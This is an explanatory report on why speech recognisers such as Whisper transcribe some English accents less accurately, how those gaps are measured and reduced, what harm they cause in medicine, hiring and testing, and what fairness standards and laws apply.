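FLEURS covers many languages, but Metzger and colleagues listened to its English recordings and describe the accent as mainstream American. A lower average error rate on FLEURS therefore doesn't show that a model transcribes Scottish or Nigerian speakers more accurately. Microsoft also claims the lowest error rate on WildASR, a benchmark by Tay and colleagues that does include accented English. But WildASR combines all its non-native English accents into a single score, and Microsoft's announcement doesn't give a WER for any individual accent.

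A newer model can be more accurate on average but less accurate on accented speech. *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (2026) compares a new recogniser with its preview version. The average WER on English fell slightly, from 5.28% to 5.22%, but the WER on a set of accented speech from the VoxPopuli collection rose from 14.75% to 15.27%.

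## Why the gaps arise, and what training on accented speech changes

The usual explanation for accent gaps is the training data. A model best learns the accents that are common in its training recordings, and developers fix only the failures their tests reveal. If this is right, training Whisper on more recordings of a neglected accent should make it more accurate on that accent. Retraining usually helps, but part of the gain often comes from something other than accent.

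### Accents in the training data

Whisper's accuracy in a language depends strongly on how many hours of that language it was trained on. Radford and colleagues found that its WER halved with every 16-fold increase. If accents of English followed the same rule, an accent with a sixteenth as many hours as American English would have twice the error rate. The real effect is probably weaker, because accents of one language share most of their words and many of their sounds, so training on American speech also helps Whisper a lot with Scottish speech.

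OpenAI hasn't published how many hours of each accent Whisper was trained on, so the closest evidence is an experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained medium-sized models on samples of the data. Average WER on 12 sets of English recordings fell only from 10.9% with an 8% sample to 9.9% with the full data, which should contain about 12 times as much speech in every accent. Recognition of a rare accent could still have improved much more, because a rare accent has little effect on the average.

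OpenAI's filtering may also have reduced the amount of usable accented speech. Its language detector labeled some English recordings as Welsh, and it was probably even more likely to mislabel strongly accented English, since Whisper often mistakes Malaysian English for Malay. OpenAI also used error rates to look for bad data, so a source full of unfamiliar accents would have ranked high. But people inspected the sources before removing any, and the faults Radford and colleagues describe are transcript problems such as missing passages and bad alignment.

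Speech collections may also be unbalanced for a social reason. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026), who surveyed more than 400 studies in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, trace the imbalance to a widespread belief that some varieties, such as General American, are correct and others, such as African American English, are not.

### Accents in developers' tests

A developer who never tests a model on an accent won't notice when it fails on that accent. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 benchmark evaluations in the technical reports for the ten model families they compared. Only 12 gave some consideration to accent diversity, and for Whisper, 4 of 13 did. Microsoft's WavLM and three families from Meta had no such evaluations, according to the paper's table, while every developer tested on mainstream American English.

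The figure for Whisper looks slightly low. It leaves out CORAAL (interviews with African American speakers that OpenAI used to test the model) and apparently the English part of Common Voice. With both included, the count is 6 of 13.

An average word error rate (WER) doesn't show gaps between accents, even when the test set is varied. The Artie Bias Corpus, one of Whisper's 13 benchmarks, labels 17 English accents so that researchers can look for bias, but Radford and colleagues report only one WER for the whole set, 6.2%. Developers who look only at the average can also miss a failure. Suppose that 5% of the speech in a test set is in one accent, and a new model doubles the WER on it from 10% to 20%. The overall WER rises by only half a percentage point, and a small improvement for everyone else would cancel that out.

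Metzger and colleagues argue that the choice of benchmarks works as a language policy. Developers all test on mainstream American English and rarely on other varieties, so recognisers handle it first, much as if a regulator or publisher had required it. Benchmarks also help developers catch drops in accuracy before release. A team that adds languages to a model will notice if its accuracy on American speech collapses, but may miss a similar collapse on Ugandan speech. This could explain some of the larger drops that Metzger and colleagues found for minority accents.

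Their count doesn't show that broader testing leads to better results. NVIDIA's Canary had about the same share of accent-conscious benchmarks as Whisper (3 of 9) but did much worse than Whisper large-v2 on Nkore speakers reading *The Little Prince*.

### Other reasons for a measured gap

Before attributing a gap to the training data, researchers have to show that it comes from accent, because one group may have worse microphones or noisier rooms. They can record everyone in the same conditions or, where that is impossible, adjust for noise afterwards. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) adjusted for noise in Fair-Speech. The researchers estimated the ratio of speech to noise in each recording, subtracted the part of the WER that this ratio predicted, and compared ethnic groups on the remainder. The differences remained in all 34 combinations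 of model and numerical precision, and the max/min ratio was on average 15% higher than before the adjustment. This method can't correct for echo or distortion.

*A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* rates 93% of its sessions as clean or only mildly noisy, based on listening to three recordings from each speaker. Noise is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of Whisper large's WER of about 38% on these speakers.

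Testing with synthetic speech avoids differences between microphones. *Accent Vector* (2026) shifted synthetic American speech towards other accents, and Whisper's WER was 5.5% with a British accent and 17.3% with a Spanish one. However, the Spanish version also scored lower on an automated measure of naturalness (2.9 against 3.6), so poor synthesis may account for part of the difference.

Speakers may also misread the prompt. If the prompt is "five thick slabs" and someone reads "five slabs", a perfect transcript counts as wrong. Comparing the transcript with what the person actually said avoids this problem. Metzger and colleagues used only the L2-ARCTIC recordings that experts had annotated, and cut coughs and chatter from the Speech Accent Archive. They also dropped ALLSSTAR recordings on which every system had a WER above 100%, but this filter catches only gross mismatches and would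 miss a single misread word.

Accent labels can mislead, especially when volunteers choose their own, as in Common Voice. A linguist standardised the labels in EdAcc, and L2-ARCTIC groups its speakers by first language, which is easier to establish than accent. Groups may also differ in ways other than the one being compared. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* that men in Fair-Speech had twice the WER of women but were also far more likely to be African American. They recommend comparing people who are alike in every other recorded respect.

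Such matching leaves fewer people in each group. Herron and colleagues give a formula for the number of speakers that each group needs:

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / δ²

Here δ is the gap the researcher wants to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of WER among speakers in the same group. The two z values depend on how certain the researcher wants to be, and at common settings they sum to about 2.8. With a standard deviation of 15 points, each group needs about 35 speakers to detect a gap of 10 points and about 140 to detect a gap of 5, while L2-ARCTIC has four speakers per first language.

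A model may also have trained on the test material. OpenAI removed overlaps with only one test collection, the TED talks in TED-LIUM. Recognisers built on language models may have trained on the text of the test sentences, even without the recordings. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (2025) found that 10,388 of the 32,796 English sentences in Common Voice's development and test sets appear word for word in the Pile, a text collection used to train language models. A decoder trained on a sentence can complete it whatever the accent, which could make gaps look smaller. The Scottish charity calls and AppTek's call-centre dialogues avoid both problems because they were unpublished.

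### Retraining Whisper on Scottish calls

Torgbi and colleagues tested whether retraining on the Scottish calls would help. They fine-tuned one copy of large-v3 on 47 hours of calls to the north-eastern advice charity and another on 46 hours of calls to the south-eastern housing association. They then tested both copies on the separate calls and the British Isles readings they had used to test the original model.

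| Model | Read speech (WER) | North-eastern calls (WER) | South-eastern calls (WER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original large-v3 | 3.64% | 33.6% | 22.2% |
| Fine-tuned on north-eastern calls | 3.98% | 24.0% | 20.8% |
| Fine-tuned on south-eastern calls | 3.97% | 30.8% | 17.3% |

The north-eastern model made 29% fewer errors than the original on calls from the north-east, and the south-eastern model made 22% fewer on calls from the south-east. These are large improvements from fewer than 50 hours of speech, compared with the 5 million hours used to train large-v3.

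Less than a third of the gain carried over to the other region. On the north-eastern calls, the north-eastern model lowered the WER by 9.6 points and the south-eastern model lowered it by 2.8. On the south-eastern calls, the south-eastern model lowered it by 4.9 points and the north-eastern model by 1.4.

The shared part of the gain could come from features common to both Scottish dialects, from phone audio, or from the transcribers' habits. The rest could reflect the local dialect, place names, or the difference in topic between benefits advice and housing. Torgbi and colleagues don't say whether the same advisers appear in both the training and test calls. If they do, the models may have learned individual voices.

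A manual review of the errors suggests that the fine-tuned models did learn something about the accents. On the calls, the original Whisper wrote "moment" for "minute" and "email" for "female", and the fine-tuned models got such words right. On the read speech, the original wrote "a bald cat" for "a bored cat" and "canvas lying" for "Cambuslang", a Scottish town. The north-eastern model transcribed both correctly.

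Fine-tuning also introduced new mistakes. The south-eastern model transcribed "mutually assured destruction" as "neutrally assured destruction", and the north-eastern one transcribed "Courtney" as "court name". Torgbi and colleagues think the models came to rely more on sounds and less on context, which would help with unfamiliar words but hurt with common phrases.

Many of the other errors were differences in style, such as "alright" for "all right". In one recording, the speaker misspoke and then corrected the mistake. Both fine-tuned models included the correction, but the reference transcript left it out. The fine-tuned models had seemed less accurate than the original on read speech, but they were about as accurate after the researchers adjusted for differences in spacing, dates and American spellings.

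But transcription style could also account for some of the gain on the calls, because the models were trained on transcripts in the same style as the test. Torgbi and colleagues don't count the errors of each type, so their results don't show how much of the gain it explains. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) raises the same doubt about published results for Swiss German. One system had been trained on its own test set, and another took 502 of its roughly 1,033 training hours from the group that made the test, with the same transcription conventions.

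A useful control would be to fine-tune a third copy of Whisper on a similar amount of speech from southern English callers to similar services, transcribed by the same people. If this copy did as well on the Scottish calls as the models in the table, it would show that those models had adapted to advice calls rather than to Scottish speech.

*PAREDA* shows how much the type of speech can matter. The researchers fine-tuned Whisper on GLOBE, a large collection of accented English, and tested it on research discussions. The large model's WER rose from 15.4% to 16.4%, and the three smaller models also got worse. A second round of training, on the discussions, then cut the large model's WER to 4.9%. The discussions have only three speakers, one per accent, and all three appear in both the training and test sets, so Whisper could have learned their voices and the jargon as well as their accents.

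GLOBE is also less varied than its name suggests. Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, note that US and England labels make up nearly 95% of it. Its failure to help is therefore weak evidence of what a balanced collection would do.

### Retraining with less damage

Torgbi and colleagues adjusted the whole model, which can make it forget some of what it knew. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that developers train while leaving the original ones alone. Bagat, Illina and Vincent (2025), in *Mixture of LoRA Experts for Low-Resourced Multi-Accent Automatic Speech Recognition*, trained a separate adapter for each of the six first languages in L2-ARCTIC and added them to the encoder of Whisper small. When the speaker's accent is unknown, the method averages all six:

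W = W₀ + (α/6)(B₁A₁ + … + B₆A₆)

W₀ is one of Whisper's original weight matrices, each product BA is the correction learned from one accent, and α is a scaling factor. A and B are much smaller than W₀, so far fewer weights need training. The decoder had a single adapter for all accents. Bagat and colleagues tested the model on speakers and sentences it had not trained on.

| Method | L2 speakers (WER) | Native audiobook readers (WER) |
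|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 13.8% | 5.8% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 12.2% | 7.9% |
| One adapter for all accents | 12.3% | 6.3% |
| One adapter per accent, averaged | 11.8% | 5.8% |

Fine-tuning the whole model reduced errors on L2 speakers by 11% but increased them on native speakers by 37%. The accent adapters reduced errors on L2 speakers slightly more, with almost no increase on native speakers.

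The researchers also left one accent at a time out of the training data and tested on it. Fine-tuning the whole model made Whisper less accurate on the missing accent than it was before. The adapters made it more accurate on every missing accent except Hindi.

When the software knows the speaker's accent, it can give the matching adapter more weight. Using only the matching adapter worked worse than averaging all six. The best results came from giving the matching adapter half the weight and sharing the rest among the other five. Much of what each adapter learns therefore seems to help all of these speakers, perhaps because they share features of L2 English, or because L2-ARCTIC's recordings resemble each other.

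Another approach is to organise adapters by type of sound instead of accent. *Mixture of Phonetic Experts Based Low-Rank Adaptation of Conformer Models* (2026) reports that this approach made 12.3% fewer errors than a single adapter on an accent left out of training. That test used a Conformer model, not Whisper.

Developers can also train an encoder to be less sensitive to accent. In *Contrastive Regularization for Accent-Robust ASR*, Thai, Dhruv and colleagues (2026) trained wav2vec 2.0 to produce similar internal representations for recordings of the same sentence by different people. The WER fell from 10.5% to 9.1% on new sentences read by new speakers with accents included in training, and from 10.0% to 7.4% on accents left out of training.

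The unfamiliar accents were easier to recognise than the familiar ones, probably because their speakers read sentences that were in the training data. A method that groups recordings by sentence could benefit especially from this overlap, so the 13% reduction on new sentences is the safer estimate of its effect.

In *Accent-Invariant Automatic Speech Recognition via Saliency-Driven Spectrogram Masking*, Sameti, Harfi Moridani and colleagues (2025) tried to hide speakers' accents. They trained a classifier that recognised six accents from spectrograms with 74.6% accuracy, and found the areas that most influenced its predictions. They then blanked out many of those areas and fine-tuned Whisper tiny on the original and masked spectrograms together.

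| Version of Whisper tiny | Audiobooks (WER) | Accented speech (WER) | Unseen accents (WER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.0% | 42.0% | 34.7% |
| Fine-tuned on audiobooks | 7.0% | 26.1% | 29.3% |
| Fine-tuned with accent masks | 6.8% | 23.4% | 26.7% |

The masks improved accuracy on unseen accents without reducing it on audiobooks, but most of the improvement on accented speech came from fine-tuning on ordinary audiobooks. The original model may have been producing text that nobody had spoken. Its character error rate on the accented speech was 37.7%, almost as high as its WER. Misheard words usually keep many of their letters, so they would normally give a lower character error rate than WER. After fine-tuning on audiobooks, the character error rate fell to 16.0%.

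The classifier's examples of standard English came from audiobooks, and its examples of the other five accents came from EdAcc's video calls. It could have told them apart partly by sound quality, so the masks may have hidden features of the recording as well as of the accent.

### How far the gains support the data explanation

Successful retraining shows that Whisper's design can handle these accents better than the released models do, but it doesn't prove that a shortage of accented speech caused the errors. Sameti and colleagues cut errors on accented speech by 38% using audiobooks alone, even though a shortage of audiobooks is an unlikely cause of those errors.

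In controlled experiments, Yong and colleagues trained a version of Meta's MMS on American audiobook readers and tested it on L2-ARCTIC. When all the training speech came from one American, adding more hours, up to 40, steadily improved accuracy on American speakers but left the character error rate on L2 speakers at around 20%. This is consistent with the data explanation. But accuracy on L2 speakers also improved without any L2 training speech when the researchers used more American speakers. With the total fixed at five hours, going from one American speaker to 15 cut the character error rate on L2 speakers from 19.8% to 15.6%.

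Adding accents helped much less. With 20 speakers, replacing up to four of the Americans with Irish, British, Canadian and New Zealand speakers made little difference. But the test included none of these accents, so Vietnamese-accented recordings might still help Vietnamese speakers. The experiment was also tiny compared with Whisper's training.

*Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?* (Herron, Hjuler and colleagues, 2026) reports the result that is hardest to explain by training data alone. The researchers trained a very simple decoder on the output of each layer of eight speech encoders, including Whisper medium's. Non-native speakers already had slightly higher error rates at the first layers, and the gap grew in the layers that were best for recognising words. The same pattern appeared in an encoder trained only on French, where a surplus of native English speakers in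 the training data can hardly explain it. The decoders were trained on English recordings and could have introduced some of the gap, though the researchers limited them to a single layer to reduce this risk.

Fine-tuning the encoders on English from Common Voice improved overall accuracy but hardly changed the gaps. Common Voice is mostly American, so this doesn't test whether training on accented speech would narrow them. But if some recordings are inherently harder to recognize, for example because second-language speakers hesitate more or pronounce the same word less consistently, then equal hours of training speech for every accent would still not produce equal error rates.

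## What unequal accuracy does to speakers, and what fairness would require

An organisation that uses Whisper has to decide how much difference in accuracy between speakers it can accept. That depends on what happens to the transcript. Someone dictating a shopping list can fix a wrong word in seconds. A patient may never see the notes generated by software during an appointment, and a job applicant rarely sees the transcript that a recruiter reads.

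### How a wrong word becomes a harm

One wrong word in a medical note can change "fifteen milligrams" to "fifty milligrams". Lin and colleagues cite research in which medical dictation software made more errors on accented speech, and other research in which dictation errors included wrong drug names and doses. Such errors could hurt a patient, but neither finding is a documented case of a misheard accent doing so. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians had a note-taking tool that the company Nabla had built on Whisper, and that the tool deleted the recordings. Without the recording, nobody can check a suspicious dose or a sentence that Whisper may have invented.

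Many employers ask job applicants to record answers to set questions. Software transcribes the answers, and a manager or a scoring program judges them. If an applicant says "I led the audit team" and the transcript has "I left the audit team", the error could count against them. Lin and colleagues cite a study of automatically scored interviews in which commercial recognisers were less accurate on L2 speakers than on native speakers. The study doesn't show how many people were turned down for a job because of such errors, and it isn't evidence about the open Whisper models.

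Computer-scored language tests can affect university places and visas. Lin and colleagues cite two studies in which a test taker's first language affected the automated score. Native speakers can have trouble too. In 2017, before Whisper existed, an Irish vet named Louise Kennedy scored too low on the speaking part of a computer-scored Pearson test that she needed for an Australian visa. Pearson defended the test, and one result can't show that her accent caused the low score.

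In *Lost in Transcription*, Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026) tested whether viewers judge speakers more harshly when captions contain errors. They took one-minute clips from four TED talks given in India and used AI voices to give each speaker either an Indian or an American accent. Each of 207 US participants watched two clips, one with accurate subtitles and one with Google Meet subtitles, which had an average WER of 31%. The table gives their average ratings out of 5.

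| What viewers rated | Accurate subtitles | Subtitles with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker, Indian accent | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Speaker, American accent | 3.88 | 3.43 |
| Content, Indian accent | 4.21 | 3.87 |
| Content, American accent | 4.26 | 3.80 |

In one experiment, viewers found the same speaker less clear and less knowledgeable when the subtitles were bad, even though they could hear the voice. The effect was about equal for Indian and American accents, so people whose accents cause more errors should be judged more harshly only because their subtitles are worse. However, the experiment compared perfect subtitles with very bad ones, and the difference between error rates of 5% and 10% might have little effect. The American voices may also not have sounded fully American, because software laid the accent over Indian speech, and this could have hidden a bias against the Indian accent itself.

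Kadoma and colleagues also tried Whisper, but chose Google Meet because it made the most errors. An earlier experiment found that caption errors didn't affect opinions of the speaker, but it compared different people, whose looks and gestures could have influenced the ratings. Both results are weak evidence about deaf viewers, who can't hear that a speaker was fluent when the captions are nonsense.

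There is the least evidence about public services. A caseworker who relied on large-v3's error-filled transcripts of the Scottish charity calls could record the wrong income or miss a benefits deadline. But those transcripts came from a research test, not from a case in which a decision went wrong.

### Repeating, slowing down and giving up

Speakers deal with many recognition failures on the spot, so those failures never reach a medical record or a recruiter. For *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 regular users of voice technology in the US about this: 86 in Atlanta, mostly Black; 61 on the Gulf Coast, including French Creole speakers; 43 in Miami Beach, including Hispanic and Black Caribbean people; and 25 in Tucson, mostly Native American. Their stories were often about assistants such as Siri and Alexa, and the study didn't test Whisper.

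| Response when the software failed | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Repeat the words | 82.8% |
| Speak louder | 72.9% |
| Slow down | 71.3% |
| Enunciate more | 66.7% |
| Change the wording | 59.7% |
| Stop using the technology | 49.8% |
| Imitate the voice assistant | 26.5% |
| Ask someone else to do it | 21.9% |

The figures for speaking louder, slowing down, enunciating and rewording exclude Atlanta. Participants there answered an earlier questionnaire with a more general question about changing their speech, and 58.1% said they did. One Gulf Coast participant said of Siri, "I put on my white voice when I use it". Another said that Siri often called the wrong person because it didn't recognise the names of Black friends.

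Over half of participants (53.5%) said they felt the technology excluded their culture, ethnicity or race. Many understood that the developers hadn't had people like them in mind, but still blamed themselves. A participant in Tucson said they always wondered "what am I doing wrong", even though they knew the fault lay elsewhere. Another in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language".

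Liang and Wassink argue that accuracy figures miss this effort and distress. Suppose someone asks a phone to call Keisha, gets the wrong person, tries again more slowly and succeeds on the third attempt in an unnatural voice. A researcher who scores only the successful recording gets a WER of zero. Someone who gives up after the first attempt leaves no later recordings to score. So a company that measures accuracy on its own users' recordings could see the WER fall because the people it serves worst have changed how they speak or stopped using the product.

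The survey has no comparison group of mainstream speakers, who also repeat themselves to Siri, so it can't show how much of this burden comes from dialect. An experiment by Wenzel and colleagues, which Kadoma and colleagues cite, did compare groups and found that when the recogniser made errors, Black participants became more self-conscious than White participants and had lower self-esteem. Since everyone in the survey was a regular user, many of the 49.8% who "stop using" the technology probably meant that they gave up on a particular attempt.

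Most participants (75.5%) would give recordings of their voices to improve recognition, although one of them also expected payment. But recordings alone may not be enough. Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* that a system can include people in its training data without serving them well.

### Four standards of fairness

Whether a recogniser is fair depends on the standard used. In Ginjala and colleagues' test on Fair-Speech, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a WER of 2.8% for White speakers and 8.5% for Black speakers, while Whisper large-v3 had 9.4% and 10.2%. Qwen3-ASR was more accurate for both groups but had a larger gap between them. The table applies four standards to Qwen3-ASR's two error rates.

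| Standard | Verdict on 2.8% and 8.5% |
|---|---|
| Equal error rates | Fails, because one rate is three times the other |
| A minimum accuracy for every group | Passes if the limit is a WER of 10%, fails if it is 5% |
| The best available result for the worst-served group | Passes if Whisper is the only alternative, since its higher rate is 10.2% |
| Equal usefulness in the task | Depends on the task |

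Equal error rates are easy to check, but a tool with a 40% error rate for both groups would meet that standard. A minimum accuracy rules out useless tools, but someone has to choose the minimum, and any gap between the groups is acceptable once both meet it. The third standard resembles the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off. Under this standard, a bad tool is acceptable if every alternative is worse.

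Equal usefulness is closest to what users care about. A phone service might work only if it gets every word of a ten-word request right. If errors fell at random, Qwen3-ASR would get about 75% of White callers' requests right (0.972 to the tenth power) and 41% of Black callers'. That inequality is serious, but either error rate is usually low enough for finding every meeting in which someone discussed pensions, because people say the word several times. To measure usefulness, one can set the highest WER at which a transcript still serves its purpose and compare the share of each group's transcripts that meet it. Lin and colleagues suggest a similar threshold for applying formal definitions of fairness to speech recognition.

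A good reason to choose Qwen3-ASR here is that it makes fewer errors than Whisper for both groups. A Black speaker who dictates a 1,000-word letter has 17 fewer mistakes to correct. Rejecting it because White speakers gain more would leave both groups worse off. Philosophers call this argument the levelling-down objection to equality.

People sometimes need a transcript as good as their rivals'. In a 100-word interview answer, Whisper would make about one more error for a Black applicant than for a White one, and Qwen3-ASR would make about six more. Switching from Whisper to Qwen3-ASR would make the Black applicant's transcript slightly better, but worse relative to the White applicant's. If recruiters react to errors as the viewers in Kadoma and colleagues' study did, the Black applicant could lose the job because of the more accurate tool.

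A tool that is accurate for most speakers can also make a service worse for the rest if it leads managers to remove the human alternative. A call centre might keep its staff while the software fails for everyone, then dismiss them once it works for most callers, leaving the others without a person who understands them.

The case for the unequal tool is therefore strong for private dictation, where nobody compares the results, but weak for interviews and exams. An organisation also rarely has to choose between just two tools. It can use the more accurate one and pay people to correct the transcripts that need it most, which makes the service more equal without making anyone's transcript worse.

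### Equal transcripts, unequal scores

Even perfect transcription wouldn't guarantee equal treatment, because newer models can score a speaker directly from a recording. *The Cost of Sounding Different*, a November 2026 study from the University of Washington, tested such models. They transcribed all five accents accurately but gave Chinese and Nigerian accents the lowest scores. Schlosser's *Accent bias* (2026) reports that the models, which came from Google and OpenAI, scored American and British speakers higher even though everyone read the same script.

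When speakers use the same words and the transcripts are accurate, neither the answers nor recognition errors can explain a difference in scores. Even a small difference can have large effects near a pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 7 and two groups average 7.2 and 6.8. If each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, 58% of the first group pass and 42% of the second.

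*VIBE* (2026) used real recordings to measure how much audio models' answers changed with the speaker's accent, and found smaller effects in hiring than in other tasks. On L2-ARCTIC, the average shift was 1.97 when the models reviewed job candidates and 8.25 when they gave advice. A larger shift means that answers differed more between accents, not that they were worse for a particular group. Models ranked similarly by bias on a second collection, the Speech Accent Archive (a correlation of 0.76), so the choice of model matters.

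*Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) found that models gave the same recording different language proficiency ratings depending on the face shown with it.

Whisper outputs only text, so if an employer gives its interview transcripts to a separate scoring model, that model has no access to the applicant's accent. The dialect in the transcript can still affect the score. *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (Dalhousie News, 2026) reports a Dalhousie University study that found language models associate different English dialects with different stereotypes. An exact transcript of "she happy" might therefore lower a speaker's score, and mistakenly transcribing it as "she is happy" might prevent that. A less accurate transcript could give the employer fairer scores, but the applicant's fair treatment would then depend on having their dialect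 replaced with standard English.

Fairness in scoring also has competing definitions. Suppose 80% of one group taking an English test meet the required standard and 50% of another do. A test that passes 90% of those who meet it and 10% of those who don't treats equally able people alike, but it passes 74% of the first group and 50% of the second. Lin and colleagues explain that when groups differ in this way, no informative test can both equalise pass rates and treat equally able people alike. Designers of a language test have good reason to choose equal treatment of equally able people, provided that the test's standard is whether listeners understand the speaker, not whether the speaker sounds American.

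### What the law says

Accent rarely has legal protection of its own. In the US, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by national origin, and federal regulations extend this to the linguistic characteristics of a national origin group. Employers may still count an accent against an applicant if it would interfere with the job. In 1989 a federal appeals court upheld Honolulu's decision not to hire Manuel Fragante, a Filipino applicant for a clerk's job that involved talking to the public. A speech recogniser's errors would be weaker grounds for rejecting an applicant, because they don't show that the public would have trouble understanding that person.

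US applicants can also challenge a tool that applies the same rule to everyone but screens out one group far more often. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, which leaves more of the enforcement to private lawsuits and state agencies. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but only by sex and by race or ethnicity. An audit could therefore miss a tool that works well for Black Americans but badly for Nigerian immigrants.

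The closest case about speech recognition in hiring is a complaint that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and others filed in Colorado in March 2025. They filed it on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman against Intuit, a software company that had refused her a promotion, and HireVue, which runs a video interview platform. They allege that automated speech recognition works worse for deaf and non-white speakers. Both companies deny wrongdoing, and HireVue says that Intuit didn't use its AI scoring in the interview. There is no public evidence that the interview involved Whisper.

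Other recent disputes concern different kinds of hiring software. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated by race, age and disability (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). A federal judge refused to dismiss the discrimination claims (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). If Mobley wins, companies that sell interview software may also be held liable for its bias. In October, the ACLU (2026) asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate a test in which applicants interpret facial expressions.

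In the UK, the Equality Act 2010 protects people from discrimination by race, which includes nationality and ethnic or national origins, but it doesn't mention accent. A Scottish job applicant might argue that a speech recogniser puts Scots at a disadvantage, since being Scottish counts as a national origin. An applicant from Newcastle would find that harder to argue, because the Act doesn't treat being from the north of England as a national origin. The employer could also defend the tool as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

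UK public bodies have an additional duty to consider equality before they act. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not doing enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The same reasoning could apply to a council that transcribes residents' calls with Whisper without testing it on local accents.

EU law prohibits discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin, so someone who claims discrimination over their accent usually has to show that the accent is linked to their origin. The EU's data protection law also limits when software alone can make decisions that seriously affect people. The EU's AI Act classes systems that select job applicants or grade students as high-risk and requires their developers to check the data for bias, but this requirement doesn't apply yet. Software that only transcribes a meeting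 generally wouldn't count as high-risk.

### What to test before using Whisper

An organisation should collect speech from the people it serves, in the situations where it will use Whisper. A hospital in Leeds, for example, needs recordings of consultations with local patients, including L2 speakers, made on the microphones its doctors will use. Medical dictation by American doctors would be a poor substitute. For African accents, Ashungafac and colleagues provide a starting point, with separate tests for fields such as medicine, law, finance and call centres.

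The test should use the whole system with its real settings, including language detection and the software that splits the audio into pieces. Lin and colleagues note that some systems treat a long pause as the end of a turn and cut the speaker off. Whisper then never receives the rest of the sentence, and a test on complete recordings would miss the problem. The test should also include background noise, because a system that is equally accurate for two groups in a quiet room may be less accurate for one of them in a busy waiting room.

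Next, the organisation should report results for each group, with the number of speakers and the uncertainty. If a group is too small for a reliable figure, people can still check its transcripts for serious mistakes.

The types of error should be separate as well. Suppose Whisper makes 80 errors per 1,000 words for each of two groups.

| Type of error | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitations and repetitions left out | 60 | 10 |
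| Other words left out | 5 | 10 |
| Wrong words | 12 | 50 |
| Added words | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 80 |

Both groups have a WER of 8%, but a reader would find group A's transcripts much more reliable. Reviewers should also mark errors in names, numbers, medicines and words such as "not", because these errors are the most likely to change a decision. An organisation that runs a voice-operated service should also count how often people in each group repeat themselves, ask for a human or give up.

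It helps to decide before the test which error rates are acceptable for the task, and what happens to people whose speech Whisper can't transcribe well enough. They might get a human transcriber, for example, or a chance to correct the text before anyone acts on it. The organisation should keep the test recordings, with the speakers' consent, and run them through any new version before switching to it, because the new version may be less accurate for some groups.
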